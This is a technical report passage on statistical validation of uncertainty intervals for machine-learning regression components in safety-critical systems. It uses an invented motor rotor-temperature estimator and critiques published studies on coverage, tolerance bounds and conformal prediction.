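The criterion more than doubles when measured coverage falls below the target, and chance has the most influence near that point. A component whose true coverage is exactly 97.5% has about a 45% chance of missing more than 25 of 1,000 cases, which would double its result. The formula also gives intervals of zero width a value of 0, the best possible, even if they never contain the true value. Barry-Straume and colleagues use the criterion to rank their methods, but they also list it as an example of a score that is not proper.

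However, in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025) name it as one of the two most dependable of the 13 measures they compared on 26 data sets. They checked how each measure ranked the quality of the uncertainty estimates. The other dependable measure groups cases by predicted uncertainty and compares that uncertainty with the actual errors in each group. The objections may still hold, because a measure may reliably separate good data sets from bad ones and still be arbitrary when two models are both close to the target, as is likely in a safety decision.

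Wibbeke and colleagues also found that the measures often give conflicting assessments of the same result, so a developer could pick whichever one makes the result look best. The team should therefore choose its measure before seeing any results, and always report coverage and width separately.

### Five methods on turbine gas temperature

The benchmark by Barry-Straume and colleagues is the published work closest to the rotor problem. They had data on 128 aircraft engines from Rolls-Royce, which also sponsored the work. They used 122 engines for training and tuning and six for testing. All methods used small neural networks, with a target coverage of 95%.

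| Method | Coverage | Mean width (°C) | Mean absolute error (°C) | CWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 70.60 | 9.09 | 70.60 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 35% | 6.80 | 6.07 | 7.79 × 10¹³ |
| Constant width from held-out errors | 94% | 32.22 | 6.73 | 86.85 |
| Network that outputs both limits | 98% | 39.67 | 7.57 | 39.67 |
| Mean-variance network | 96% | 37.14 | 6.52 | 37.14 |

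The paper calls the ensemble "bootstrap" and the constant-width method "delta". Barry-Straume and colleagues conclude that the mean-variance network offers the best overall balance, but its lead over the constant-width method depends on a small difference in coverage. The reported criterion values fit a target of 95% and an η of 50, and they imply that the constant-width method covered 93.9% of the cases. If it had covered 95%, its criterion value would have been about 32 instead of 87, and it would have ranked first instead of fourth. Six engines are too few to settle such a small difference.

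The ensemble had the smallest average error and by far the worst coverage. The poor coverage is weak evidence against ensembles because the noise term seems to be missing from the calculation. According to the paper's method section, the interval should include both the disagreement between the networks and the variance of the remaining errors, which is the noise term. The reported root-mean-square error of 7.4 °C would alone give a 95% interval about 29 °C wide, but the reported width is only 6.8 °C.

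Other figures are also inconsistent. The constant-width method covers at least 99.4% of cases in each of the three flight phases (take-off, climb and cruise) but only 94% overall. Its width, which should be constant, is about 37 to 38 °C in each phase but 32 °C overall. If the models and data were the same, the overall figures would have to lie between those for the phases, so the phase results may come from separately trained networks. The ensemble's overall row also repeats its climb results almost exactly. Whatever its correct overall coverage, the ensemble missed the target by a wide margin, covering 26% of cases at take-off and 56% in cruise. The study is good evidence that a small average error doesn't guarantee correct intervals, but weak evidence for any ranking of the other four methods.

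The older comparison by Dewolf and colleagues is less ambitious but better documented, with ten data sets and 50 splits of each. At a nominal level of 90%, dropout networks without a noise term covered between 31% and 96% of cases across the data sets. With a predicted noise variance, they covered between 86.5% and 100%. After split conformal calibration, the average coverage of every method on every data set was between 89.0% and 91.3%, except for one average of 85.9%. No method had the narrowest intervals on every data set.

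Calibration leaves less data for training. Dewolf and colleagues set aside half of their training data for it. When they set aside only a quarter, the intervals became 7% narrower on average and the coverage did not change significantly. When they trained on all the data and calibrated on the same cases, the coverage of some models fell sharply.

These results are more favourable than engineers should expect in use. Random splits make the calibration and test cases exchangeable, but data from real drives may not be exchangeable with the calibration cases. Neither study tested 97.5% intervals, which leave fewer cases in the tails to learn from.

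### Coverage tests and variance tests with heavy tails

If a model predicts a standard deviation σ for each case, engineers can also check it by dividing each error by its σ to get a z-score. The mean of the squared z-scores should be 1. This check can detect σ values assigned to the wrong cases, which a comparison of averages can miss. In his 2023 paper, Pernot shuffled the predicted σ values among 5,000 simulated cases, so they no longer matched the errors. The average squared error still agreed with the average predicted variance, with a ratio of 0.98, but the variance of the z-scores rose from about 1 to 53.8.

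A few extreme errors can dominate a variance test. A single z-score of 20 among 1,000 cases adds 0.4 to the mean square, which could turn a good result into a failure. In a coverage test, the same case counts as only one miss. The mean square is therefore unreliable when errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. The motor studies suggest that temperature estimators can have such errors.

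In 2024, Pernot measured the difference on 33 data sets of material properties, for which random forests had predicted both a value and an uncertainty. He took the predicted value ± 1.96σ as the 95% interval and accepted a data set if the confidence interval for its coverage overlapped the range from 94.5% to 95.5%.

| | Coverage test | Variance test |
|---|---|---|
| Data sets too heavy-tailed to test | 10 | 16 |
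| Accepted | 18 | 13 |
| Rejected | 5 | 4 |

The two tests agreed on 13 of the 17 data sets for which both gave a result. The five data sets that the coverage test rejected all had slightly too much coverage, at most 97%, which is harmless for safety. The coverage test also takes less computation because it doesn't repeatedly resample the data.

It depends on a coincidence, however. Pernot found that the z-scores closely followed Student's t distributions, most of them with heavier tails than the normal distribution. If such a distribution is scaled to a standard deviation of 1, about 95% of it lies within ±1.96 almost regardless of how heavy the tails are, as long as it has more than three degrees of freedom (fewer degrees mean heavier tails). The coincidence does not hold at other levels, and Pernot says that his approach applies only to 95%. For a two-sided 97.5% interval, the normal distribution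 gives ±2.24σ. With five degrees of freedom, that range contains only 96.6% of the errors, so the miss rate is 3.4% instead of 2.5%.

A one-sided 97.5% bound is an exception. It lies at 1.96σ, the upper end of the central 95% interval, so both leave out the top 2.5% of errors if the errors are symmetric around zero.

The restriction to 95% comes from converting σ into limits with a fixed factor. If the component outputs its limits directly, as a conformal or quantile method does, engineers can count the misses at any level, and the binomial bounds hold no matter how heavy the tails are.

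## Setting a pass criterion with a 97.5% interval

A component can reach 97.5% coverage and still be unsafe. If the rotor network's intervals were ±30 °C, they might contain 97.5% of the true temperatures, but the motor can tolerate an underestimate of only 10 °C. A pass criterion therefore has to compare the errors with the error margin.

### Deriving the error margin from the system

In the invented motor, the 10 °C margin was the difference between 160 °C, the highest safe temperature, and the 150 °C at which the control unit cuts the power. But power doesn't fall instantly. Suppose the magnets suffer lasting damage at 162 °C. When the estimate reaches 150 °C, the control unit takes two seconds to confirm it and then lowers the torque over eight seconds, so that the driver doesn't lose power abruptly. If the rotor keeps heating at its fastest rate of 0.2 °C per second, it gains another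 2 °C in that time:

error margin = damage temperature − cut-off limit − heating rate × delay

This gives a margin of 162 − 150 − 0.2 × 10 = 10 °C, so the 160 °C in the specification already allowed for the delay. With a 30-second delay, the margin would shrink to 6 °C.

The delay starts only when the estimate reaches 150 °C. If the network's output lags behind a rotor that heats quickly, that lag is already part of the prediction error, and engineers shouldn't deduct it twice. They do have to deduct the uncertainty of the reference sensor, so the specification counts measured underestimates above 9 °C as misses.

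The margin is partly a design choice. A cut-off at 145 °C would raise the margin to 15 °C, so a less accurate network would pass, but the car would lose power more often.

In *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a thesis written with Leonardo's helicopter division, Dalla Corte (2026) proposes a general version of this calculation for regression components in aircraft. The tolerance is the largest deviation the system permits, divided by the factor by which later processing can amplify an error. For the rotor, this factor is 1. If a later step doubled every error, the tolerance would be half as large.

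The thesis uses this calculation only when neither a regulation nor a comparable conventional system supplies a figure, and its own example shows the risk of relying on those sources first. A network predicts how far a helicopter's latitude and longitude will change in the next ten seconds, to help the pilot line up with a runway. Dalla Corte takes the tolerance from a navigation requirement of 0.3 nautical miles, which becomes about 0.2 in each direction, or 370 metres, many times the width of a runway. At the top permitted speed of 160 knots, the helicopter covers 0.44 nautical miles in ten seconds. Even in a turn of three degrees per second, a formula that assumes straight flight would be wrong by only about 0.12 nautical miles, so a component that had learned nothing about landings could pass. The requirement limits errors in an aircraft's estimated current position, which has little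 to do with how wrong this prediction can be before it misleads a pilot.

### Three criteria that are easily confused

With a margin of 10 °C, "the component meets 97.5%" could mean any of these:

- Margin criterion: in at least 97.5% of drives, the error stays within the margin.
- Interval criterion: the intervals contain the true value in at least 97.5% of drives, and their average width stays below a set limit.
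- Risk criterion: the probability of an error beyond the margin is below a value that comes from the hazard, such as 0.1%.

The margin criterion limits the 97.5th percentile of the underestimates to 10 °C but doesn't limit the remaining 2.5%, which could all be 11 °C or all be 50 °C. Meeting the interval criterion shows that the component's ranges are right on average, which matters if another part of the system uses them. The risk criterion is the same as the margin criterion if the tolerable probability is 2.5%, but engineers can set that probability as low as the hazard requires.

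Three invented models show how the results can differ. Each outputs an upper bound for the rotor temperature. The interval criterion requires this bound to be on average no more than 10 °C above the estimate, and the risk criterion allows 0.1%. The percentages are true long-run rates, so they have no sampling error.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underestimates beyond 10 °C | 0.05% | 4.2% | 1% |
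| True values above the upper bound | 6% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Average distance from estimate to bound | 5 °C | 9.6 °C | 8 °C |
| Margin criterion | pass | fail | pass |
| Interval criterion | fail | pass | pass |
| Risk criterion | pass | fail | fail |

Model A is very accurate, but its bounds are too tight. It is safe if the control unit uses only the estimate. Model B has correct bounds, which are 6 °C above the estimate in steady running and 18 °C above it after a hot restart. After many restarts, Model B underestimates the temperature by 10 to 18 °C, which is within the bound but beyond the margin. This doesn't show in the average because 70% of the drives are steady.

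If the interval criterion required every bound, not just the average, to lie within 10 °C of the estimate, any underestimate above 10 °C would also be a miss. A component that passed this stricter criterion would then also pass the margin criterion.

The rotor specification uses the margin criterion, because it allows an underestimate of more than 10 °C in at most 2.5% of runs.

### Tolerance bounds from ordered errors

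Engineers can test the margin criterion by counting misses, as in the previous section, or by sorting the errors. Unlike counting, sorting produces a temperature that shows how close the component came to failing.

Suppose the engineers take the largest underestimate from each of n independent drives. Each error has a 97.5% chance of lying below the 97.5th percentile of all drives, so the chance that all n do is 0.975ⁿ, which falls to 4.9% at n = 119. In the other 95.1% of tests, the largest error is at or above that percentile, so the engineers can say with 95% confidence that at least 97.5% of drives have an error no greater than the largest of the 119. If that error is 8.7 °C, adding 1 °C for the sensor gives 9.7 °C, and the component passes narrowly.

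For a range with two ends, the smallest and largest signed errors have to enclose 97.5% of the population. The chance that they fail to do so is

n × 0.975ⁿ⁻¹ − (n − 1) × 0.975ⁿ

This first drops below 5% at n = 188. The number is larger because the population can extend beyond the sample at both ends. NCSS's *Tolerance Intervals*, the manual of a statistics program, gives the general formula, which also lets engineers drop extreme values when they have more data. With 308 errors, the interval can run from the second smallest to the second largest.

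These bounds, which go back to a 1941 paper by Samuel Wilks, assume only independent draws from one continuous distribution. With too few cases, the confidence is low. SigmaZone's *nonparametric method*, another software manual, gives the example of 25 cases, whose full range encloses 95% of the population with 35.8% confidence. For 97.5% of the population, the confidence would be 12.9%.

ISO's *Statistical interpretation of data: determination of statistical tolerance intervals* also gives a method for normally distributed values. With 30 runs, the one-sided bound would lie about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. This method needs 89 fewer runs, but it assumes a normal distribution in the tail, where the motor studies found errors far too large to fit one.

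Another drawback of using the minimum of 119 runs is that good components often fail. Half the time, the largest of 119 errors lies above the 99.4th percentile. A component that exceeds the margin in only 1% of drives, well inside the limit of 2.5%, has a 30% chance of passing. With 1,000 runs and up to 16 misses allowed, its chance of passing is about 97%. A manufacturer who can do only 119 runs needs a component with a true miss rate of around 0.1% to be reasonably sure of passing.

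### Fixing the interval and bounding the probability of leaving it

Conformal prediction calculates an interval's width from a chosen probability, but the risk criterion fixes the width and engineers need the probability. In *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms*, Singh, Sarna and colleagues (2023) reverse the calculation by finding the widest conformal interval that fits inside the fixed one. The miss rate allowed for that conformal interval is an upper estimate of the probability of a value falling outside the fixed interval, because any value outside the fixed interval is also outside the conformal interval.

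In the earlier rotor example, the engineers had 199 calibration drives with one hot reading from each, and the five largest underestimates were 14.8, 10.2, 9.6, 8.4 and 7.9 °C. The largest error that fits inside the 10 °C margin is 9.6 °C, the 197th smallest. A bound at this height has a coverage of at least 197/200, or 98.5%, so the estimated probability of an underestimate beyond the margin is 1.5%. For an interval of constant width, the whole method therefore reduces to

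(1 + number of errors beyond the margin) / (n + 1)

The 1 in the numerator is important. Singh and colleagues omit it from their simplified formula for symmetric intervals of constant width. If none of the 199 errors exceeded the margin, that formula would give a probability of zero, whereas the full method gives 0.5%.

This guarantee, like the coverage guarantee of conformal prediction, holds only on average over many calibration sets, so a single estimate can easily be too low. If the true probability were 2.5%, about 27% of calibration sets with 199 drives would give an estimate below that. To limit this risk to 5%, the engineers have to use the exact binomial bound. For two errors beyond the margin in 199 drives, this bound is 3.1% instead of 1.5%, so the component would fail even a limit of 2.5%.

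Singh and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data with two inputs, using four kinds of model and between 100 and 1,000 data points. In every case, the estimated coverage of a fixed interval of ±10 was on average slightly below the true coverage, as it should be, but individual estimates varied, especially when there were few data points. Four of the six researchers work for the reinsurer Munich Re. An average guarantee is useful to a company that insures many different models, since estimates that are too low and too high can balance out, but it is less useful to the maker of one motor controller, who has only one estimate.

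When the conformal intervals vary in width, the method offers more than a count because it calculates a probability for each input and averages these probabilities over a separate set of inputs. This set doesn't need true values, so the rotor engineers could use currents and speeds from cars on the road, whose rotors have no temperature sensors.

Dalla Corte turns the same kind of count into a requirement. The "exceedance rate", the share of test errors whose absolute size is above a safety threshold, must stay within a limit that depends on the consequences of a failure. The proposed limits are 10% for minor consequences, 5% for major, 3% for hazardous and 1% for catastrophic. (According to the thesis, EASA's guidance did not yet allow learned components whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic.) Engineers must subtract an allowance from each limit, large enough that the true rate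 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the measured rate plus the allowance.

For the allowance, the thesis suggests Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its true value. The bound is valid but requires many more independent cases than an exact binomial calculation with the same confidence. With a limit of 5% and no exceedances, it requires 1,981 cases, compared with 180 for the binomial calculation. With a limit of 1%, it requires 49,518, compared with 917.

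### When only one direction is dangerous

Both the exceedance rate and the simplest version of the conformal method use absolute errors. A rotor network that overestimates by 12 °C in 4% of drives and never underestimates by more than 5 °C would fail a 2.5% limit, although its errors can't damage the magnets. Another network could pass even though all its large errors are underestimates.

Engineers should therefore record errors with their sign and apply the limit to the dangerous side. *Towards certification* (2024) sets out a validation procedure for industrial regression models and applies it to predictions of an aircraft fuselage's reserve strength. Across about a million test cases, the predictions have an R² of 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit. The procedure still separates dangerous overestimates of the reserve from cautious underestimates.

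The pass criterion has to check errors of the dangerous sign, which depends on the quantity being estimated. If errors are defined as true value minus estimate, the dangerous errors are positive for the rotor's temperature and negative for the fuselage's reserve, so a test program copied unchanged from one project to the other would check the harmless side.

A one-sided criterion needs fewer runs, 119 instead of 188, but it is justified only if errors in the other direction are harmless. A car that loses power while overtaking may be in more danger than one with a damaged motor. In that case, overestimates also need a limit, with a margin derived from their own hazard analysis.

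### Acting on the upper bound

So far the control unit has used only the estimate. It could instead cut the power when the upper bound reaches 160 °C. If the rotor is hotter than 160 °C while the bound is below 160 °C, the true temperature exceeds the bound. A correct 97.5% bound therefore limits such cases to 2.5%.

If the bound has a constant width, this is another way of choosing the cut-off. An allowance of 10 °C gives the existing cut-off of 150 °C, and one of 7.9 °C would raise it to 152.1 °C. The two rules differ only if the width varies, as it does for model B, where the control unit would cut the power at an estimate of 154 °C in steady running and 142 °C after a restart.

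The next table compares the rules for model B, assuming normally distributed errors and single readings. A missed cut leaves the power on with the rotor at 160 °C, and a needless cut turns it off at a harmless 145 °C.

| Power goes off when | Missed, steady | Missed, restart | Missed, all | Needless, steady | Needless, restart | Needless, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate reaches 150 °C | 0.05% | 14% | 4.2% | 5% | 29% | 12% |
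| Upper bound reaches 160 °C | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.2% | 63% | 19% |
| Either of these happens | 0.05% | 2.5% | 0.8% | 5% | 63% | 22% |

Acting on the upper bound makes restarts much safer but steady running less safe, because it allows the same 2.5% everywhere. Combining the rules removes this disadvantage, but almost two thirds of restarted motors at 145 °C then lose power unnecessarily, and drivers would soon complain. Only a network that estimates the temperature better after a restart would really solve the problem. Until then, reducing the torque instead of cutting it off would make the false alarms less annoying.

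Model A shows why this use depends on the interval criterion. Its bound is only 5 °C above the estimate, so the control unit would wait until the estimate reached 155 °C and miss 6% of cases. The same network misses 0.05% of them with the old cut-off at 150 °C.

### A published case: the fatigue life of aircraft wings

Ladrón, Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues (2025), in *A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures*, report an error bound, a measured coverage and a confidence interval for a safety-relevant regression model. The model predicts how many flights a military aircraft can make before a detectable crack starts at one of 38 places in its wing. Neural networks estimate the stresses in flight and the damage those stresses cause, and a standard formula converts the damage into a number of flights.

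The data cover seven types of mission and four levels of stress concentration (how strongly a hole or notch raises the local stress). For each place in the wing, the researchers used five missions for training, one for tuning and one for testing. They set the error bound at the 95th percentile of the relative errors in the tuning data, averaged over many random resamples, which was 13.5%. In the test data, 95.24% of the errors were within this bound, with a 95% confidence interval from 88.25% to 98.69%. They conclude that the true life lies within 13.5% of the prediction with approximately 95% confidence.

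The paper doesn't state the number of test cases behind this coverage, but the reported figures imply that it was 84. A coverage of 95.24% fits 20 out of 21, 40 out of 42, 60 out of 63, 80 out of 84 or 100 out of 105, but only 80 out of 84 also gives the reported confidence interval. The full test set has 121 cases, so about 37 are missing, presumably because they fall outside the range of 1,000 to 1,000,000 flights to which the researchers restricted the calculation.

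Restricting the test set to this range reduces the largest error from 425% to 17.65%. The 425% error must be an overestimate, because a predicted life can't be more than 100% too low, and overestimates are the dangerous kind of error. Ladrón and colleagues argue that large errors above a million flights are not a safety hazard, because lives that long are not critical, whereas a short life means an early failure. That is reasonable, but the range also excludes lives below 1,000 flights, which would be the most urgent.

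Even within the range, four misses in 84 cases show, with 95% confidence, only that coverage is at least 89.4%. Establishing 95% coverage with four misses would require 181 independent cases. A tolerance bound would have made better use of the data. If the researchers had decided beforehand to use the largest test error as the bound, they could have claimed, with 95% confidence, that 96.5% of cases lie within 17.65%.

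The 84 cases are not independent, although the analysis above treats them as if they were. Up to four cases can share a place and mission and differ only in stress concentration, so they have the same predicted stresses. In the worst case there are only 38 independent cases. If two of the 38 were misses, the confidence interval would run from 82% to 99%.

Three other details affect what the 13.5% means:

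- The calibration data were also the tuning data, on which the researchers had adjusted the networks by hand. This tends to make the bound too small, although the measured coverage shows no sign of it.
- The bound ignores direction. For safety, only a life shorter than predicted matters, and the paper leaves it to future work to penalise such errors more heavily.
- The errors are percentages of the true life, but the final range applies them to the predicted life. For a prediction of 100,000 flights, the paper's range is 86,500 to 113,500, while the correct conversion gives about 88,100 to 115,600. The paper's lower limit is slightly too cautious, so the slip does no harm.

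The researchers also checked whether their test data were suitable, using the procedure from *Towards certification*. The procedure flags test cases that are unusually close to the training data or unusually far from it, and accepts a split if at least 95% of the test cases are neither. In the fatigue study, three of the 121 test cases were too close and eight were too far away, so 90.9% were neither. The researchers call the split adequate, although it misses the 95% threshold.

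The "true" lives come from the conventional calculation that the networks are meant to speed up, not from cracks in real wings. The study therefore gives good evidence that the networks reproduce this calculation closely for lives of practical interest, but it doesn't show how well the networks or the calculation predict real cracks.

There is also no stated limit on how large the model's 13.5% error could have been. Suppose an operator inspects each place after a third of its predicted life. A prediction would have to be three times too high before a crack could appear ahead of the inspection, so an error of 13.5% would easily be acceptable. If the operator instead flew the wing to 95% of its predicted life, an error of 13.5% would be too large.

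### Why 97.5%?

The 97.5% figure most likely comes from statistical habit, since the 97.5th percentile is the upper end of a central 95% range. *Towards certification* uses the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles in this way to decide whether a test case is too close to the training data or too far from it, a use unrelated to any hazard.

The ISO standard on tolerance intervals refers only to a "specified" proportion and confidence level, and leaves the user to choose both. None of Dalla Corte's four limits is 2.5%, and the thesis justifies them mainly as ambitious but achievable with current methods, which is based on what networks can do rather than what a helicopter can tolerate. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a statistical certification procedure and tries it on automatic emergency braking, but leaves the comparison with an independently established regulatory threshold to future work.

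Engineers therefore have to choose the level and justify it based on the hazard. Suppose one drive in 1,000 would overheat the rotor if the power stayed on, and the component fails in 2.5% of these. A fleet of 100,000 cars making two drives a day would have 200 such drives daily and, at worst, five damaged motors. This might be tolerable if a damaged motor only means an expensive repair, but it would be unacceptable if the damage can lock the wheels at speed.

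If the fleet could tolerate only one such failure a year, the component would have to succeed in all but one of 73,000 overheating drives. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 219,000 test runs without a failure. No manufacturer will do this on a test bench, so other protections have to provide most of the risk reduction.

A higher level also makes the criterion harder for the network to meet. In the earlier example with normally distributed errors, the one-sided 97.5% bound of 7.8 °C fits inside the margin, but the 99.9% bound of 12.4 °C would not. The engineers would then have to improve the network, lower the cut-off temperature or shorten the delay.

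The confidence level also needs a justification. With the 1-in-10,000 risk that Dalla Corte allows, a 97.5% claim requires 364 runs without a miss instead of 119. Engineers should set the margin, the interval level and the confidence level before the validation runs begin, because afterwards they could easily find a combination that the component happens to pass.

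## Coverage in particular conditions and after conditions change

Suppose long hill climbs make up 5% of the drives in the invented example, and the rotor network's intervals contain the true temperature in only 60% of them. If coverage is 99.5% on all other drives, the overall coverage is

0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 99.5% = 97.5%

The component reaches its nominal coverage level, but 20 of its roughly 25 misses in 1,000 drives would come from the 50 climbs, where the motor is hottest.

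Marginal coverage is the coverage across all inputs, and conditional coverage is the coverage for one particular input. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example in which a doctor's predictions could be right for 95% of all patients and still be wrong for every patient under 25.

### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every input

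Conformal prediction guarantees only marginal coverage. Engineers would prefer 97.5% for every single input, but Barber and colleagues restate an earlier theorem that rules this out. If the inputs are continuous and nothing is assumed about the distribution, any method with such a guarantee must output intervals of infinite average length at almost every input. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Pick one exact input, such as a current of 212.4 A, a speed of 3,107 revolutions per minute and a coolant temperature of 41.3 °C. The calibration data will almost certainly not contain exactly this combination.
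2. Imagine a second motor that behaves like the first, except in a tiny region around this input, where its rotor is at 400 °C. If the region is small enough, the calibration data will almost certainly not reveal which motor they came from.
3. The method has only the data to go on, so it outputs the same interval for both motors.
4. The guarantee must hold for the second motor too, so the interval must contain 400 °C with a probability of at least 97.5%.
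5. The same argument works for any other temperature. The interval must therefore contain every temperature with that probability, and no method with finite intervals can do this.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) show in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that at least 97.5% of the intervals at such an input would have to be infinitely long. A method that outputs "any temperature" 97.5% of the time and an empty range the rest of the time would satisfy the guarantee, and no method can do much better.

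Nobody expects a real motor to behave like the second one. If engineers assume that the temperature distribution changes smoothly with the inputs, some methods approach conditional coverage as the amount of data grows. The theorem shows that a claim about coverage at every input depends on an assumption such as smoothness, not that coverage is uneven in any given motor. The engineers have to defend that assumption. Smoothness can fail where a cooling system has a real jump, for example when a thermostat opens.

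A weaker aim would be 97.5% coverage in every group that makes up at least 5% of drives, however someone defines the group. A crude way to achieve this is to keep the overall miss rate at or below 0.025 × 0.05 = 0.125%. Even if all the misses fall in one such group, its miss rate is then at most 2.5%. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better, because the group could be any scattered collection of inputs. For the rotor, this means intervals with a nominal level of 99.875%, which need at least 799 calibration drives. With normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 4 °C, the one-sided bound would rise from 7.8 to 12.1 °C, above the 10 °C error margin.

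### Separate calibration for each condition

Engineers can get useful guarantees for a limited number of groups that they define in advance. They sort the calibration drives into climbs, hot restarts and so on, and calculate a separate Q from the errors in each group. In use, the component applies the Q for the current condition. This method, called Mondrian conformal prediction, guarantees at least 97.5% average coverage within each group, provided the groups don't depend on the calibration data.

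The minimum number of cases now applies to each group. A finite 97.5% interval requires 39 climbs, and a bound with 95% confidence requires 119. The engineers would need about 780 randomly chosen drives to get 39 climbs, so deliberately recording typical climbs would take fewer drives. Calibrating each of the 96 combinations in the rotor specification separately would take 3,744 drives, or 11,424 with 95% confidence.

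The specification's requirement applies to rotors whose true temperature is above 130 °C, but the component has only an estimate. Drives should still be grouped by true temperature, because grouping by the estimate would put a hot rotor with a badly low estimate in the cool group. The Mondrian method can group them by true temperature by testing each possible temperature against the errors of the group it would belong to. Suppose Q is 6 °C for rotors up to 130 °C and 11 °C for hotter ones, and the estimate is 128 °C. Temperatures from 122 to 130 °C pass the first test and those from 130 to 139 °C pass the second, so the interval runs from 122 to 139 °C.

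Conditions can also overlap, as when a car restarts hot and then climbs a hill. Engineers could treat every combination as a separate group, but the number of groups doubles with each yes-or-no condition. Barber and colleagues allow groups to overlap and use the largest Q among the groups a case belongs to. If Q is 12 °C for climbs and 11 °C for restarts, a restart followed by a climb gets 12 °C. This guarantees the coverage for climbs and for restarts, but not for drives that are both, unless the engineers also define those as a group.

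None of this helps with a condition the car can't recognise. A long climb shows up in the data as several minutes of high torque, but old coolant may not show up at all. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, look for such conditions by working backwards from a hazard. For an automated parking system, they trace collisions with pedestrians to measurable conditions such as rain, fog, light and the sun's angle.

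An algorithm then learned the limits of safe operation from simulated drives. An engineer needs to check its results. One pair of rules accepts fast drives in heavy rain if the fog value is below about 2,615 and rejects them if it is above. The paper measures fog by visibility in metres, so the rules appear to accept these drives when visibility is worse and reject them when it is better.

### Searching the results for uneven coverage

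The validation results may reveal conditions with low coverage that nobody had defined beforehand. Small groups make these hard to detect, because dividing the drives into groups and averaging the gaps between each group's coverage and 97.5% then measures mostly chance. If every group has 40 drives and a true coverage of exactly 97.5%, the average gap will still be about 1.8 percentage points.

Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, train a classifier to predict from the inputs whether an interval will contain the true value. If coverage is the same everywhere, no classifier can do better on average than always predicting a 97.5% chance. If a classifier does better on cases it was not trained on, coverage is uneven. The size of its advantage gives an estimate of the average coverage gap, though the estimate tends to be too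 low. In the hill-climb example, a perfect classifier would find an average gap of 3.8 percentage points.

Training a classifier to predict misses makes better use of the data than checking fixed groups, but it is difficult at a 97.5% coverage level. A thousand drives contain only about 25 misses to learn from, so if the classifier finds no pattern, that is weak evidence that coverage is even across conditions.

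### What a single pooled estimate concealed

The same problem affects field data, where engineers often count all successes and failures together. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, present a method that keeps a separate count for each situation, such as "rain, high wind, night". With r successes and s failures, its default settings give an estimated success rate of

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

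and an uncertainty of 2 / (r + s + 2), which falls from 1 towards 0 as data accumulate. If the system is only 80% sure that it is raining, a failure adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. The method then combines the estimates according to how often each situation occurs, much like the weighted validation results earlier, and carries over the uncertainty about those frequencies.

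Herd and colleagues first tested CUBICS on a simulated detector with a known failure rate in each of eight situations. After 5,000 cycles, the estimates were close to the true rates and were less certain for rare situations. This was a basic check, because the simulation satisfied all the method's assumptions. The method also had exact information about which situation applied, so the check didn't test how it splits counts.

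The second test used a neural network that detects people and vehicles in BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving images. For people, the results included these:

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
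| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The pooled figure does not show that detection was poor in fog, or that only 22 people appeared in that situation. The combined CUBICS estimate is also 65.3%, because its weights come from the same images, although its uncertainty is 21 times as large. A reader who looks only at the combined estimate would also miss the poor detection in fog, so the benefit of CUBICS comes from its separate rows for each situation.

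Herd and colleagues treat the fog result mainly as a lack of data, which calls for more testing or a restriction on use. But the result may already be evidence that the rate is lower in fog. If the 22 detections are independent, the exact 95% confidence interval is 8% to 45%, well below the pooled rate. They may not be independent, because several of the people could be in the same image.

The small groups are also sensitive to wrong labels. Herd and colleagues moved up to half of the clear-day results into other situations and concluded that the method still works under moderate mislabelling. That seems too optimistic for the fog group, where moving 1% of the clear-day results into it would add 42 people, raise the estimate from 25% to 51%, and reduce the stated uncertainty to 0.03.

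With even less data, the estimate mostly reflects the starting assumption. The test images contained one truck in fog at night, which the detector missed. CUBICS starts from a detection rate of 50%, so its estimate for this situation is 33%, with an uncertainty of 0.67.

For the rotor, engineers could count each instrumented drive as a success or a failure, but the current version can't use the size of an error. It also gives old results the same weight as new ones, so its estimates react slowly when conditions change.

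### What changes when the motor is in use

A component can be well calibrated for every known condition at launch and still lose coverage later. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe covariate shift, in which the inputs occur in different proportions but the relation between inputs and true values stays the same. They list three causes: faults in sensors or software, changes in the environment, and data that were unrepresentative from the start. For the motor, the relation itself can change too:

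| Change | Distribution of the inputs | Rotor temperature for the same inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sale in a hotter country | More hot coolant | Unchanged |
| New coolant that carries away less heat | Perhaps unchanged | Higher |
| Ageing sensor that reads the current 3% low | Slightly lower currents | Higher |

The third row is easy to underestimate because resistive heating rises with the square of the current. If a current reading is 3% low, the heating calculated from it is about 6% low.

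### Weighted conformal prediction

When only the proportions of the inputs change, engineers can adjust the calibration without collecting new temperatures. They weight each calibration case by the density ratio, which is how common its input is in the new use divided by how common it was in the calibration data.

Suppose 40 of 400 calibration drives took place in hot weather, and the car goes on sale in a country where half of all drives are in hot weather. Each hot drive gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and every other drive gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. These weights add up to 400, and a new hot drive adds another 5. Q is the smallest calibration error such that the drives with errors up to that size have at least 97.5% of the total weight of 405. The new drive's weight is counted as if its error were larger than every calibration error, so the calibration drives with errors above Q can have a total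 weight of at most 0.025 × 405 − 5 = 5.1, which is enough for one hot drive. If the largest errors all come from hot drives, Q is therefore the second largest error. Without weights, it would be the tenth largest.

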